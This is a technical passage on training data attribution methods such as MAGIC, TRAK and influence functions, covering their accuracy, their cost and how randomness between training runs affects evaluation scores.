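*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates these derivatives exactly by backpropagating through the training steps. It starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters and works backward one step at a time. For each example in a step's batch, it records how the output would change if that example had counted slightly more. It then converts the gradient into one with respect to the parameters before that step. Adding up an example's records gives its derivative, which includes every indirect effect on later steps. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) follows the same recursion but approximates the result.

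In the two-target model that stops at $\theta=1$, the derivative of the output with respect to the weight of target 1 is 0.097, so the predicted output without that target is 0.90. Retraining gives 0.88, and influence functions predicted no change from 1.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on instructions and answers. When they removed 1% of those examples, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude.

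The comparison favours MAGIC in one respect. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the initial parameters and the order of the data the same in every run, so that the outputs could differ only because of the missing examples. MAGIC predicts the result of a particular run with these settings, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC estimate the average over many possible runs, and even a perfect estimate of that average could miss the result of a single run. Ilyas and Engstrom consider predicting a single run more useful in practice, since developers usually want to know how an example affected one particular trained model.

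Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image this took 15 minutes on one processor, far less than TRAK or EK-FAC needed. But each further image takes another 15 minutes, while the total time for TRAK or EK-FAC hardly grows. MAGIC also requires the derivatives to change only gradually as the data weights change, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the attribution then leaves out the effect that examples had during those steps.

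### Why linear predictions don't require a fixed kernel

A network can have an LDS close to 1 without being a fixed-kernel predictor, because any smooth function is almost linear over a small enough range, including the function that takes a training set and returns a trained network's output.

One example is the model $f(x)=u^2x_1+v^2x_2$, whose kernel changed a great deal during training. When the model is retrained with the target of its one training example raised by 10%, its prediction at the query (0, 1) rises by 0.000345. Differentiating through training predicts a rise of 0.000354, an error of less than 3%. Using the example's weight alone gives about twice the true rise, because this leaves out the reweighting term.

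The derivative is valid only near the original data. If the target doubles, the derivative predicts a rise of 0.0035, but the true rise is 0.0029. With a fixed kernel, one set of weights would give the exact effect of any change in the labels, however large. A method like MAGIC has to differentiate through a new training run after a big change in the data.

MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect when 1% of the training data is removed and clearly weaker at 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this decline to curvature in how the output depends on the data weights. The decline doesn't prove that the kernel has changed, because deletion effects don't add up exactly even in a Nadaraya-Watson average with a fixed kernel.

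### Randomness between runs

Most tests don't fix the order of the data or the initial parameters, so part of the difference between two retrained models is noise that no attribution method could predict. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this lowers the scores. Let $\lambda$ now stand for the variance of the output between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. If the tester averages $R$ runs for each subset, the measured correlation is

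$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. The formula applies to ordinary correlation, which stayed within about 0.02 of rank correlation in their tests. Setting $\rho=1$ gives the highest score that a perfect method could expect.

| Model and data | Noise ratio $\lambda$ | Highest score, one run per subset | Highest score, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
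| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 could therefore mean that a method is poor or that the tester used too few runs. Adding runs for each subset reduces the noise only slowly. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct the score for it. With this correction, they could reproduce the usual five-run score with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings. Scores from methods such as TRAK also vary from run to run, which is another reason to average over several networks.

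Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the average output is too narrow a target. Suppose that when a certain example is in the training set, half of all runs give a probability of 0.1 and half give 0.9, and that when it is removed, every run gives 0.5. Including the example doesn't change the average, but it makes the output of any single run unreliable. They therefore try to predict the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, and they found training examples that change it drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

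In the same work, Mlodozeniec and colleagues give influence functions a new justification by showing that they emerge as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that influence functions can exactly answer a different question from the one people usually ask. The new justification doesn't make them accurate for a particular run that stopped early, as in the two-target model.

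### Language models and larger removals

Few tests on language models involve retraining from scratch. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports one for models trained on books from Project Gutenberg. The experiment removed the 20, 50 or 100 training samples with the most influence on a generated sentence, between 0.1% and 0.6% of the training set, and then trained a new model. It covered only four sentences and was mainly meant to check the tail-patch score, a measure that needs less compute. To compute that score, a tester trains the finished model a little further on the samples that an attribution method ranks highest and measures how much more likely the sentence becomes.

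*LoRIF* (2026) recommends the tail-patch score for the largest models, for which an LDS would take far too much computation. On smaller models, methods with a higher LDS generally had a higher tail-patch score too, except for one that ranks examples by how similar their internal representations are to the query's. The two tests also measure different things. Extra training on a document shows what the finished model can still learn from it, which may be a lot even if the document made no difference the first time because other documents contained the same information.

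Adding up scores can also fail. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes experiments that divide the training data into 8 groups and retrain on four, or into 12 groups and retrain on three. Additive scores had an LDS of 0.34 in one experiment and 0.03 in the one with 12 groups, though the latter used only two random seeds and its result may not be typical. Additive scores can't represent a skill that the network learns only when two groups are combined, because each group is scored separately.

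Repeated facts make outputs especially hard to trace in language models, as the tests with invented facts showed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* links part of the problem to the common practice of averaging a document's gradient over all its tokens. Scoring the tokens separately and combining only the highest scores improved the results.

How much data one can remove before linear predictions become inaccurate also depends on which examples one removes. MAGIC's near-perfect scores are for random sets, which rarely contain every copy of a repeated example. In the earlier example with ten copies of C, deleting one copy lowers the output by 0.07, so adding up the effects predicts a fall of 0.7 for all ten, but the true fall is 5.67. If a tester keeps each example with probability one half, all ten copies disappear together in about one subset in a thousand, so a method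 could make this mistake and still have an excellent LDS.
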